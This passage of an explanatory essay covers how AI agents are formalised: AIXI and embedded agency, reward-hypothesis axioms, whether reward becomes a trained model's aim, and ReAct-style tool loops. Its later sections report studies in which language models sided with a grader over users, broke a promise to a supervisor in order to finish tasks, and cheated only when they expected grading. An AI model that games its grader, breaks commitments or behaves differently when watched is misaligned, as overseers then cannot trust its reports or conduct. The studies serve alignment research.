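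*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) develops the wider objection through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, affects the game only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no clear input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of material as everything else.

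The purest version of Alexei is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The rightmost sum covers all programs that would produce the given observations and rewards in response to the given actions. A program of length $\ell(q)$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simpler environments count for more. The rest of the formula selects the action with the highest expected total reward through step $m$. No computer can run AIXI, but AIXI considers only environments that a computer can run. It therefore can't consider an environment that contains AIXI itself or, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, one that contains another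 AIXI.

Treating the agent as part of the world causes problems even for very simple choices. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the \$10, it assigns zero probability to taking the \$5, so calculating the expected value of taking the \$5 involves dividing zero by zero.

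An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for a proof of what each choice yields, takes the \$5 if it finds a proof that the \$5 choice yields more, and otherwise takes the \$10. Consider the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0". If this were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the \$5. The statement would then be true, because the agent would never take the \$10 and an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The agent can prove all of this, so it can prove that the statement is true if provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable. An agent that searches for long enough therefore takes the \$5.

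Alexei never has this problem, because he treats the game as a function from button presses to results and can ask what any press would do. The two-box picture assumes that such a function exists, that the agent's thinking uses none of the world's resources, that nothing in the world can rewrite the agent's policy, and that the reward is safe from interference.

### Attempts to do without the two boxes

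*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes these assumptions in two steps. The first moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the current policy outputs a proposed next policy, but the environment determines what the next policy actually is. No agent can then do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for each agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

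Next, they let the environment carry out the agent's computations as well. The value of a history of agent states $\pi_{<t}$ becomes

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

where $\rho$ is the environment, $u$ a utility function and $\gamma_t$ the weight on step $t$. Separate actions and observations have disappeared. The only choice left is the programmers' choice of the initial bits, $\pi_1$, up to a maximum length. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern in it, its "heart", survives stray patterns from outside. Once the grid starts running, the border between the patch and its surroundings may blur or vanish.

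They admit that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backward, because it hides the interaction and makes the agent's behavior harder to reason about. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence at all, since it assumes so little. Self-reference also remains a problem in this setting. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) reports work by Fallenstein and Soares on self-modifying agents, in which one naive approach allows an agent to put off an important task indefinitely.

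Wyeth and Hutter try a smaller change. Their "joint AIXI" uses one universal predictor for both the agent's actions and what it perceives, as if the same laws produced both. They test it in about the simplest environment possible, where the reward repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably learns this rule. The proof relies on worst-case sequences, which a real joint AIXI might never produce. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem for deterministic environments, but Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to work in environments that involve chance.

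The more successful approach relies on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same device. They avoid paradoxes by answering at random in borderline cases. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that an ideal predictor with such an oracle belongs to the class of things it can predict, unlike AIXI. She proves that this predictor learns partial rules, such as "every second bit repeats the one before", even if no computable process generates the other bits. Joint AIXI could miss this pattern. Her proof also covers rules that only put bounds on probabilities.

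*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a full theory of agents on this basis. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions along with what they will perceive. If the universes an agent considers include the true one, its predictions converge to the truth. Predicting its own actions can change how an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its policy as separate from the world defects, while an agent of the kind the paper describes can take its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and cooperate.

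These agents can reason about themselves, but they still need unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of AIXI with reflective oracles, and a serious one, and it applies to the new theory as well. The theory therefore doesn't solve Emmy's problem of fitting a model of the world into a small part of that world.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, start from that difficulty. Their agent is a finite automaton that runs inside a larger computation, such as the Game of Life, so it is always smaller than its world. They prove that if, over some fixed number of steps, the only outside cells that can affect the agent's internal state are its input cells, then the rest of the world behaves as a partially observable Markov decision process and the agent behaves as a policy with a memory. The input may include a reward but need not. This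 result helps to explain why separating agent from environment works as well as it does.

The two-box picture is accurate as long as the world can affect the agent only through its inputs. A chess program very nearly meets this condition. So does a coding agent while its commands affect only the project it is working on, but not once a command rewrites its scaffold or replaces its weights. Within those limits the picture is very useful, because it lets people define a best policy, prove that a method finds it, and compare agents on the same task. None of the embedded theories offers comparable tools for everyday engineering.

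### The missing model of the agent

Reinforcement learning separates the agent from the environment, but its theory is mostly about the environment. Abel and colleagues call this focus the "environment spotlight", the first of their three dogmas. They argue that without a standard model of an agent, the field struggles to define precisely even basic categories such as "model-based" and "model-free" agents, roughly those that do and don't use a model of the environment. They want to balance the study of environments with general models of agents, which might help researchers discover laws about agents.

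The recent definitions for language models only partly support them. Li and colleagues specify the environment in seven components but define the agent as a single function from histories to actions. O'Connor's triple describes the machinery around the model but treats the model itself as a black box. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* names parts of the agent, but leaves a rigorous account of how policies, histories, budgets and constraints interact to future research.

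## Reward as the definition of a goal

Reinforcement learning may lack a standard model of the agent, but it defines the agent's goal as maximising expected return. The reward hypothesis extends this to goals in general. In Richard Sutton's version, quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward.

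This wording limits what can count as a goal. A scalar is a single number, so a goal can't consist of two values that nobody is willing to trade off against each other. Because the value is an expected one, only the average result counts, however widely the results vary. If the total is a sum over time, each step has to make its own contribution to it.

The hypothesis doesn't depend on the notation. Planners often write goals as costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and active inference represents preferences as predictions. The hypothesis also doesn't imply Sutton's further claim that a system without reward has no goal.

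### Goals as acceptable behaviour

To test the hypothesis, one first has to decide what a goal is. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function so that a learner, Bob, will do it. Alice could specify her task in three ways:

- She could list the acceptable policies. The reward must then make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.
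- She could rank policies, perhaps leaving some unranked. Someone who only says "reach the exit quickly" hasn't said whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still, and a ranking can include this.
- She could rank trajectories, for example to ask for the exit within 30 steps or, failing that, a halfway point within 20.

Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state.

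A small example shows why. Suppose a delivery robot circles a building and passes two pillars on each lap. It can pass each pillar on the left or the right, and it comes out in the same place either way. People need to be able to predict what it will do, so its owner accepts "always left" and "always right" but not a mixture. Let $V(a, b)$ be the value of taking side $a$ at the first pillar and side $b$ at the second:

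$$V(a, b) = w_1\, r_1(a) + w_2\, r_2(b)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards at the two pillars. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ come from discounting, and they are the same for every policy because the choice of side doesn't affect where the robot goes next. It follows that

$$V(L, L) + V(R, R) = V(L, R) + V(R, L)$$

because both sides of the equation contain the same four rewards. If "always left" and "always right" both have the highest possible value, $v_*$, the left-hand side is $2v_*$. The two mixtures then also add up to $2v_*$, and since neither can exceed $v_*$, both are optimal too. It doesn't help to ask only that the two consistent policies be better than the mixtures, without being equally good, because their sum would then have to be larger.

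Abel and colleagues use the reverse case, a task that requires each of two actions in exactly one of two states. They note that no reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid either. Rewards can partly express some other tasks. If the owner accepted every policy except "always right", no reward could make the three acceptable policies equally good without making the fourth equally good too. But a slightly higher reward for going left would make all three better than the fourth.

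The paper gives an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists. The method calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, then looks for rewards that make these policies better than any policy that differs from one of them by a single action. The failures also occur outside contrived examples. In experiments with random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, nearly all conditions produced some sets that no reward could express. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. The environments were tiny, though, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold elsewhere.

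They also prove that some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments, but not by the same reward in both. Alice therefore needs to know which environment Bob will be in before she writes the reward.

### When reward can depend on the past

The delivery robot's owner can easily fix this by giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot passes a pillar on the same side as the last one. "Always left" and "always right" now earn the maximum, and the mixtures earn nothing. The only part of the past that this reward depends on is the side on which the robot passed the last pillar. Adding that side to the state makes the reward Markov again, just as adding the number of searches did for the can-collecting robot's battery.

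So the impossibility result is about what a reward can express given a particular description of the state. It still limits designers, because they can't always add what the description is missing. A reward that depended on the robot's whole history would have to distinguish about a million histories after only 20 pillars. Abel and colleagues exclude such rewards partly because they doubt that a system could reasonably be expected to learn from them.

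### Goals as preferences over outcomes

Bowling and colleagues are dissatisfied with defining a goal by behaviour, as a list of acceptable policies, because achieving it would require little more than carrying out one of them, which takes hardly any intelligence. They start instead from preferences over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Since the world involves chance, the preferences also cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The environment determines which lotteries an agent can bring about, but it is not part of the goal's definition.

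Their first four conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in their theory of rational choice:

1. *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence.* A is at least as good as B exactly when a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
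4. *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ that ranks every lottery by its average utility. And that is already enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward can depend on the past. The reward for a step $t$ after history $h$ is simply the change in utility:

$$r(t;\, h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

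The undiscounted sum of these rewards is the utility of the whole history. But an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute the rewards, and so may anyone watching it.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. They state it as an indifference between two lotteries. Given the other four axioms, it amounts to this:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

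Here $t \cdot A$ means step $t$ followed by the future $A$. Putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them, by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, but can't change it in any other way. The equation can be rearranged so that everything about $A$ is on one side:

$$u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A) = u(t \cdot B) - \gamma(t)\,u(B)$$

This quantity is the same for every future, so it depends only on the step. If we call it $r(t)$, we get

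$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

which is the rule for returns from the formal model. The main theorem is that a Markov reward and a discount of this kind exist if and only if all five axioms hold. The discount may vary from step to step, and it comes from the preferences. In practice, engineers usually choose a single discount rate themselves.

The delivery robot's task fails the fifth axiom. Suppose a history is worth 1 if the robot always keeps to the same side and 0 otherwise. The one-step futures "left" and "right" are then both worth 1. If we put "left" in front of each, the first is still worth 1 but the second is worth 0. The difference in value has gone from 0 to 1, but the axiom requires the new difference to be a multiple of the old one.

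A person can rationally want a robot to keep to one side, just as a country can rationally want its drivers to do so. The fifth axiom is therefore hard to defend as a requirement of rationality. It seems better to treat it as a test of whether the description of each step contains everything that matters about the past. By contrast, many people think a rational agent has to obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

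### Two goals that break the axioms

Completeness is the easiest of the four to doubt. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed as values that may not be comparable. A court choosing between a stricter, fairer sentencing policy and a more lenient one may rank neither above the other without regarding them as equally good. If someone made the strict policy slightly fairer, the court would still not rank them, whereas any improvement would break a true tie. A single number per policy can't represent this pattern, but two numbers could, one for justice and one for mercy.

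Sensitivity to risk can conflict with independence. Suppose a rescue coordinator can save three miners for certain or take an 80% chance of saving four and otherwise save nobody. She chooses the certain rescue. On another day she faces the same choice, but there is a 75% chance that bad weather will prevent any rescue, and she has to choose her plan before the forecast arrives. The options are now a 25% chance of saving three and a 20% chance of saving four. Since neither plan is certain to save anyone, she chooses the one that could save four.

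Many people find both choices reasonable, but no utility function gives both. If saving nobody has a utility of 0, the first choice requires $u(3) > 0.8\,u(4)$. The second requires $0.25\,u(3) < 0.2\,u(4)$, which is the same as $u(3) < 0.8\,u(4)$. (Ordinary caution, such as caring less about each additional can of drink, is no problem, because a utility function can level off.)

Defenders of the axioms reply that people with such preferences make choices that are bad by their own standards. Suppose the coordinator starts with the plan to save three and pays a small fee to switch to the plan to save four. If the weather turns out well, she faces her original choice and pays again to switch back. If it turns out badly, there is no rescue. Either way she has paid for nothing. Similarly, the court might exchange the lenient policy for the strict one, which it doesn't consider worse, and then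 exchange that for a slightly less merciful version of the lenient policy. It ends up with a policy it considers worse than the one it started with.

These arguments show that such preferences are risky, but I don't think they show they're irrational. 

The coordinator can decide on a plan and stick to it, and the court can refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up. Both then avoid the loss, provided they remember their earlier choices. Some versions of the theory do not assume completeness, and Bowling and colleagues trace these to the economist Robert Aumann.

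Another way to keep independence is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Saving nobody after turning down a guaranteed rescue might be worse than saving nobody when no guaranteed rescue was available. If these are different outcomes, the coordinator's choices fit a utility function. But with enough detail, almost any pattern of choices could fit one.

### A description that fits everything

This leads to the opposite worry, that the hypothesis is too easy to satisfy. Take any policy $\pi$ that picks one action in each state, and define a reward as follows:

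$$R(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it is optimal. The can-collecting robot that got stuck waiting for ever is optimal under a reward for waiting. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal because they all have a return of zero.

This is compatible with the impossibility results, because a reward can single out any one policy, except for its behavior in states it never reaches, but can't always separate a chosen set of policies from all the others.

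If every behaviour maximises some reward, calling a system a reward maximiser may be uninformative. Bowling and colleagues suggest in a footnote that reinforcement learning might be necessary for artificial intelligence as well as sufficient, because a system able to achieve everything we mean by goals would have to maximise expected reward, at least implicitly. At most, this shows that the system's problem can be restated as a reinforcement learning problem, and the engineer's two-line rule solves such a problem without learning.

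A reward description is informative when it is much simpler than the behaviour and predicts what the system will do in new conditions. For example, if the robot is given the battery that never runs flat, "it wants cans and avoids rescues" predicts that it will eventually stop recharging, while "it wants to follow the two lines" predicts that it will carry on as before. Both descriptions fit the robot's behaviour with the old battery perfectly, so the only way to choose between them is to change the conditions and see what it does.

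### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, goes further, claiming that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward" (quoted by Bowling and colleagues). To maximise its food, for example, a squirrel needs to perceive nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. Silver and his co-authors argue that maximising a simple reward in a rich enough environment requires all these abilities, so each one doesn't need its own goal. They also conjecture that a sufficiently powerful agent learning by trial and error would acquire the abilities in practice, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need.

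The argument is a serious objection to the idea that a simple goal can only produce simple behaviour. It also explains why abilities might develop together, since a squirrel's memory is useful only if it serves the same goal as its eyesight.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that animals and people pursue several objectives, which a single number represents poorly. They also think relying on a single number is dangerous, because an agent that maximises it may sacrifice whatever it leaves out. A defender can answer that a reward may weigh several objectives, with weights that depend on the state, so that food counts for more when the squirrel is hungry. That works if the objectives can be traded off against each other, as the completeness axiom assumes.

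Abel and colleagues raise the separate question of whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour. A method can also be sufficient in principle but impractical. A random search through programs would eventually find an intelligent one, but it would take far too long. Even if reward is enough, something else may be enough too. Accurate text prediction could be called a reward, and language models could then count as support for the hypothesis, but the hypothesis would again risk fitting everything.

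### What a trained system pursues

The discussion so far has treated reward as a way to state a task. Abel and colleagues point out that reward can also serve as a trail of "bread crumbs" that helps a learner find a solution. Neither use determines what the trained system will pursue.

Alex Turner argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people too readily assume it will pursue reward. His point is easiest to see in the rule that many training methods use to change a policy's weights $\theta$:

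$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \hat A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last term is the direction of weight change that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. As in GRPO, $\hat A$ measures how far the reward was above or below average, and it determines how strongly the action becomes more or less likely. The reward arrives after the action and changes the weights, so the policy need not observe or represent it. Similarly, a breeder can produce fast dogs by keeping the fastest ones, even if the dogs don't care about speed.

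An experiment by Langosco and colleagues is consistent with Turner's argument. They rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so both behaviors earned the same reward. Turner did not rule out that a system could come to aim at reward; he argued only against assuming that it would.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether this happens in language models. They accept Turner's point that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Usually the grader rewards what the developers want, so good behaviour alone doesn't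 show whether a model is reward-seeking. They therefore change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and test whether its behaviour changes to match.

They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The documents never showed a model following either preference. If $R$ is the rate of double quotation marks, the measure is

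$$R(\text{grader: double, users: single}) - R(\text{grader: single, users: double})$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The preferences have to be opposed because, in early tests that gave only one party's preference, models inferred that the others would want the same thing, so it was unclear whom they were trying to please. The method is also a good test of Turner's argument. The documents bring no reward for either style of quotation mark, so a model with only reinforced habits would have little reason to change its style to suit the grader.

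Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law more often as training went on. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to the documents in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

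They also tested honesty. In this test a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without it. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set implied the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
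|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on any documents. So the striking change is the fall to 9% when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that its developers preferred a finished task. A second test, which tempts the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

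This is good evidence that reward can become part of what a system pursues, at least in some situations. It doesn't show that reward is the model's final aim, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal. They also studied a single training run, mostly with short tasks, and had to adjust the documents a good deal before the method worked reliably.

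The result may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks. The study was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could just mean that the documents needed more work. Still, a null result is what one would expect if reward-seeking depends on the details of training.

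### When reward becomes an aim

Recent theory treats reward-seeking as one trait among many that training can make more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait $s$ is

$$\Delta \bar s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar w}$$

where $w$ is how strongly training favours each output and $\bar w$ is its average. Suppose half of a model's programs contain long comments, and these pass their tests 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If training favours programs in proportion to how often they pass, the covariance is 0.05 and the average is 0.5, so the share with long comments rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. Nobody rewarded comments. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that correlated with reward did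 become more common, although the reward function ignored them.

This supports Turner's account of the mechanism, since reward selects for whatever traits tend to accompany it. But one of those traits may be thinking about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. That suggests the model earned some of its reward by taking the grader into account.

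The variety of the training tasks may decide whether training favors reward-seeking. Suppose there is enough computing power for 10,000 attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be useful in 1,000 attempts if there are 10 kinds of task, but in only 10 attempts if there are 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader rewards might help in all 10,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy mathematical model and finds that reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is diverse enough.

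Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. On this view, Turner was right that reward doesn't automatically become a model's aim, but the broad training developers now use makes it more likely to do so.

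Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

A model may also pursue reward only where it expects to be graded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, and it learned to cheat on graded tasks. On requests unrelated to grading or hacking, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do such things when it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Describing this model as maximising reward is therefore useful in some conversations but misleading in others.

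## Foundation models placed in a loop with tools

That version of Claude behaved differently because of a few words in its prompt. People who build agents from language models deliberately use this sensitivity. They write the goal into the prompt, and ordinary code turns the model's reply into actions.

### How a continuation becomes an action

The model only continues text, and the scaffold does everything else:

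```
text = instructions + list of tools + task
repeat:
    reply  = model(text)          # continue the text
    text   = text + reply
    action = find_action(reply)   # ordinary pattern matching
    if action is "finish": stop
    result = run(action)
    text   = text + result
```

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the form of this loop that most agents still use. In one example, the agent takes three turns to find out which magazine is older, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. It has tools to search Wikipedia, find a phrase on the current page, and give the final answer.

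On the first turn, the reply contains `Search[Arthur's Magazine]`. The code recognises the pattern, runs the search and adds the start of the article to the text, including the dates 1844–1846. The model then receives the longer text. It already covers one magazine, so the likely continuation is a search for the other, and the code adds an article that gives 1989 as the starting date. On the third turn both dates are in the text, the reply is `Finish[Arthur's Magazine]`, and the code stops the loop. (Yao and colleagues wrote this run by hand and put it in the prompt as a pattern for the model to follow on new questions.)

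Commercial agents work in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds its prompt from general instructions, tool definitions, a note on which folders it may change, the current folder and the user's request. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the text gets too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool.

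The goal of such an agent is in the text. If someone changes the question to "Which magazine lasted longer?", the agent pursues a different goal with the same weights and code. The agent's progress is also in the text, so a different model can take over halfway. Mini-swe-agent's developers report that switching at random between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, models from two different companies, improved performance. People can also edit the text. In one of Yao and colleagues' household games, the run failed because the model had written something false about its situation. When a person deleted the false sentence and added hints to a later remark, the run succeeded.

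The loop does not require a reward. Yao and colleagues write the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ contains the observations and actions so far. The context is the trajectory from the formal model without the rewards.

### Plans without feedback

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration that text predictors had learned something useful about how to act, which wasn't obvious before anyone built this loop. It tested versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and Codex (an early code-writing model, not the later agent), with between 117 million and 175 billion weights. The prompt contained one household task with its steps, followed by the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast". The model then wrote the steps for the new task without further training.

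The plans were for VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions, such as walking and opening. Combined with the objects in the house, these give 47,522 permitted steps. Huang and colleagues measured whether plans for 88 tasks were executable and correct. A plan was executable if the simulator could interpret every step and no step broke common sense, for instance by taking milk out of a closed fridge. To measure correctness, they asked ten people whether the steps would complete the task.

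The largest model wrote sensible plans that the simulator could hardly ever run. A phrase like "microwave the chocolate milk" is clear to a person but matches no permitted step. Huang and colleagues therefore used a second language model to turn each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and chose the permitted action with the highest score:

$$\arg\max_{a}\,\Bigl[\,\max_{\hat a}\; C\bigl(f(\hat a), f(a)\bigr) + \beta\, P(\hat a)\Bigr]$$

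Here $\hat a$ is one of several phrases sampled from the planning model, $a$ is a permitted action, and $f$ turns each of them into a vector. $C$ measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, $P$ is the average log-probability that the planning model gave the phrase, and $\beta$ sets the weight of $P$. The permitted action then replaced the original phrase in the prompt, so that the model planned the next step from an action the simulator could perform. The method also replaced the fixed example with the known task most similar to the new one.

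| Plans written by | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights), untranslated | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, translated | 73% | 66% |
| Codex (12 billion weights), untranslated | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, translated | 79% | 55% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

Translation made far more plans executable, but people judged fewer of them correct. Correctness fell for both models, but each fall was only slightly larger than its standard error, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gain in executability. Huang and colleagues found two main causes of the fall. The translator handled compound steps badly, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, and some plans stopped early because the simulator had no suitable action. Human-written plans were also limited to the simulator's actions, which helps explain why they scored below GPT-3's free text.

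Executability is a poor measure by itself. The largest version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and was far smaller than GPT-3, wrote executable plans 39% of the time, mostly by repeating the example regardless of the task.

GPT-3 also got no feedback from the household, so its breakfast plan did not depend on whether there was any milk. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that observe the effects of their actions and adapt to them. By that definition, GPT-3 was only a planner here.

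### Acting, reading the result and acting again

Yao and colleagues supplied the missing feedback. They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without changing its weights. They also let the model write remarks to itself between actions. Formally, they enlarged the set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible texts. A remark $\hat a_t$ doesn't change the environment, but it becomes part of the context for later decisions: $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat a_t)$. A remark might be a list of the task's parts, or a useful fact, such as that desk lamps are usually on desks or shelves.

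"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested PaLM, a language model prompted to write remarks about its reasoning between actions. One test was ALFWorld, a text game in which the player has to find and use household objects, sometimes among more than 50 locations. With two worked examples per type of task, PaLM solved 57% of 134 new games on average and 71% with the best choice of examples. Without the remarks, its best result was 45%. BUTLER, a system trained to imitate 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, solved 37%. On a simulated shopping site, PaLM with remarks bought a suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 29% for a system trained by imitation, 29% for one trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, and 60% for expert human shoppers.

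A prompted model therefore beat one that had learned from reward on the same task. However, PaLM was a very large model trained on an enormous amount of text, and the competition was not especially strong. Another team had already done much better than BUTLER by training GPT-2 on 3,553 games. Yao and colleagues left that result out of their comparison because the team had trained one model on all the task types together.

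The loop helped less with factual questions. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, PaLM got 27% right with the loop and 29% when it reasoned from memory. When checking factual claims, it got 61% right with the loop and 56% from memory. In a sample that Yao and colleagues checked by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of the failures with the loop. But PaLM made more reasoning errors with the loop, including repeating the same thoughts and actions.

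*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on tasks like ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples and the new task, rather than to the alternation of remarks and actions or the content of the remarks. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, could affect the results. This is a serious objection to the idea that the prompt gave PaLM a general ability to plan.

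The loop is still in use. SWE-bench still compares language models in "just a simple ReAct agent loop" with a shell and no other tools. Bolin's description of the Codex prompt lists no worked examples of similar tasks, so newer models seem to depend much less on such examples. Their training probably now supplies what the examples used to.

Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models as World Models*, tested models on a simpler task, in which the models chose every move. The agent started in the bottom-left corner of a five-by-five grid and had 50 moves to reach a target. The prompt described the grid and the goal and listed the moves so far. When it also included the target's location, in the top-right corner, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Gemini reached the target in 95–100% of episodes. Two small Gemma models never reached it. A conventional reinforcement learning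 agent needed several hundred moves of practice to learn the route, because it couldn't connect the coordinates it received with what it was supposed to do.

The models did worse when the target was in a random place and the prompt didn't say where. The best result was 86%, although sweeping back and forth across the grid covers every square in 24 moves. The models tended to get stuck in one region, while reinforcement learning agents learned to search systematically. Asking for a plan before each move raised GPT-4's score from 70% to 84% but lowered the older Gemini's from 68% to 27%. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

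In this test, the prompt included a note after each move that there had been no reward. The model therefore received a reward signal, but only as text, and the signal did not change its weights.

### Why a text predictor can pursue a goal

During pretraining, a model processes text that people have written, and each step changes its weights $\theta$ to make the actual next token more likely:

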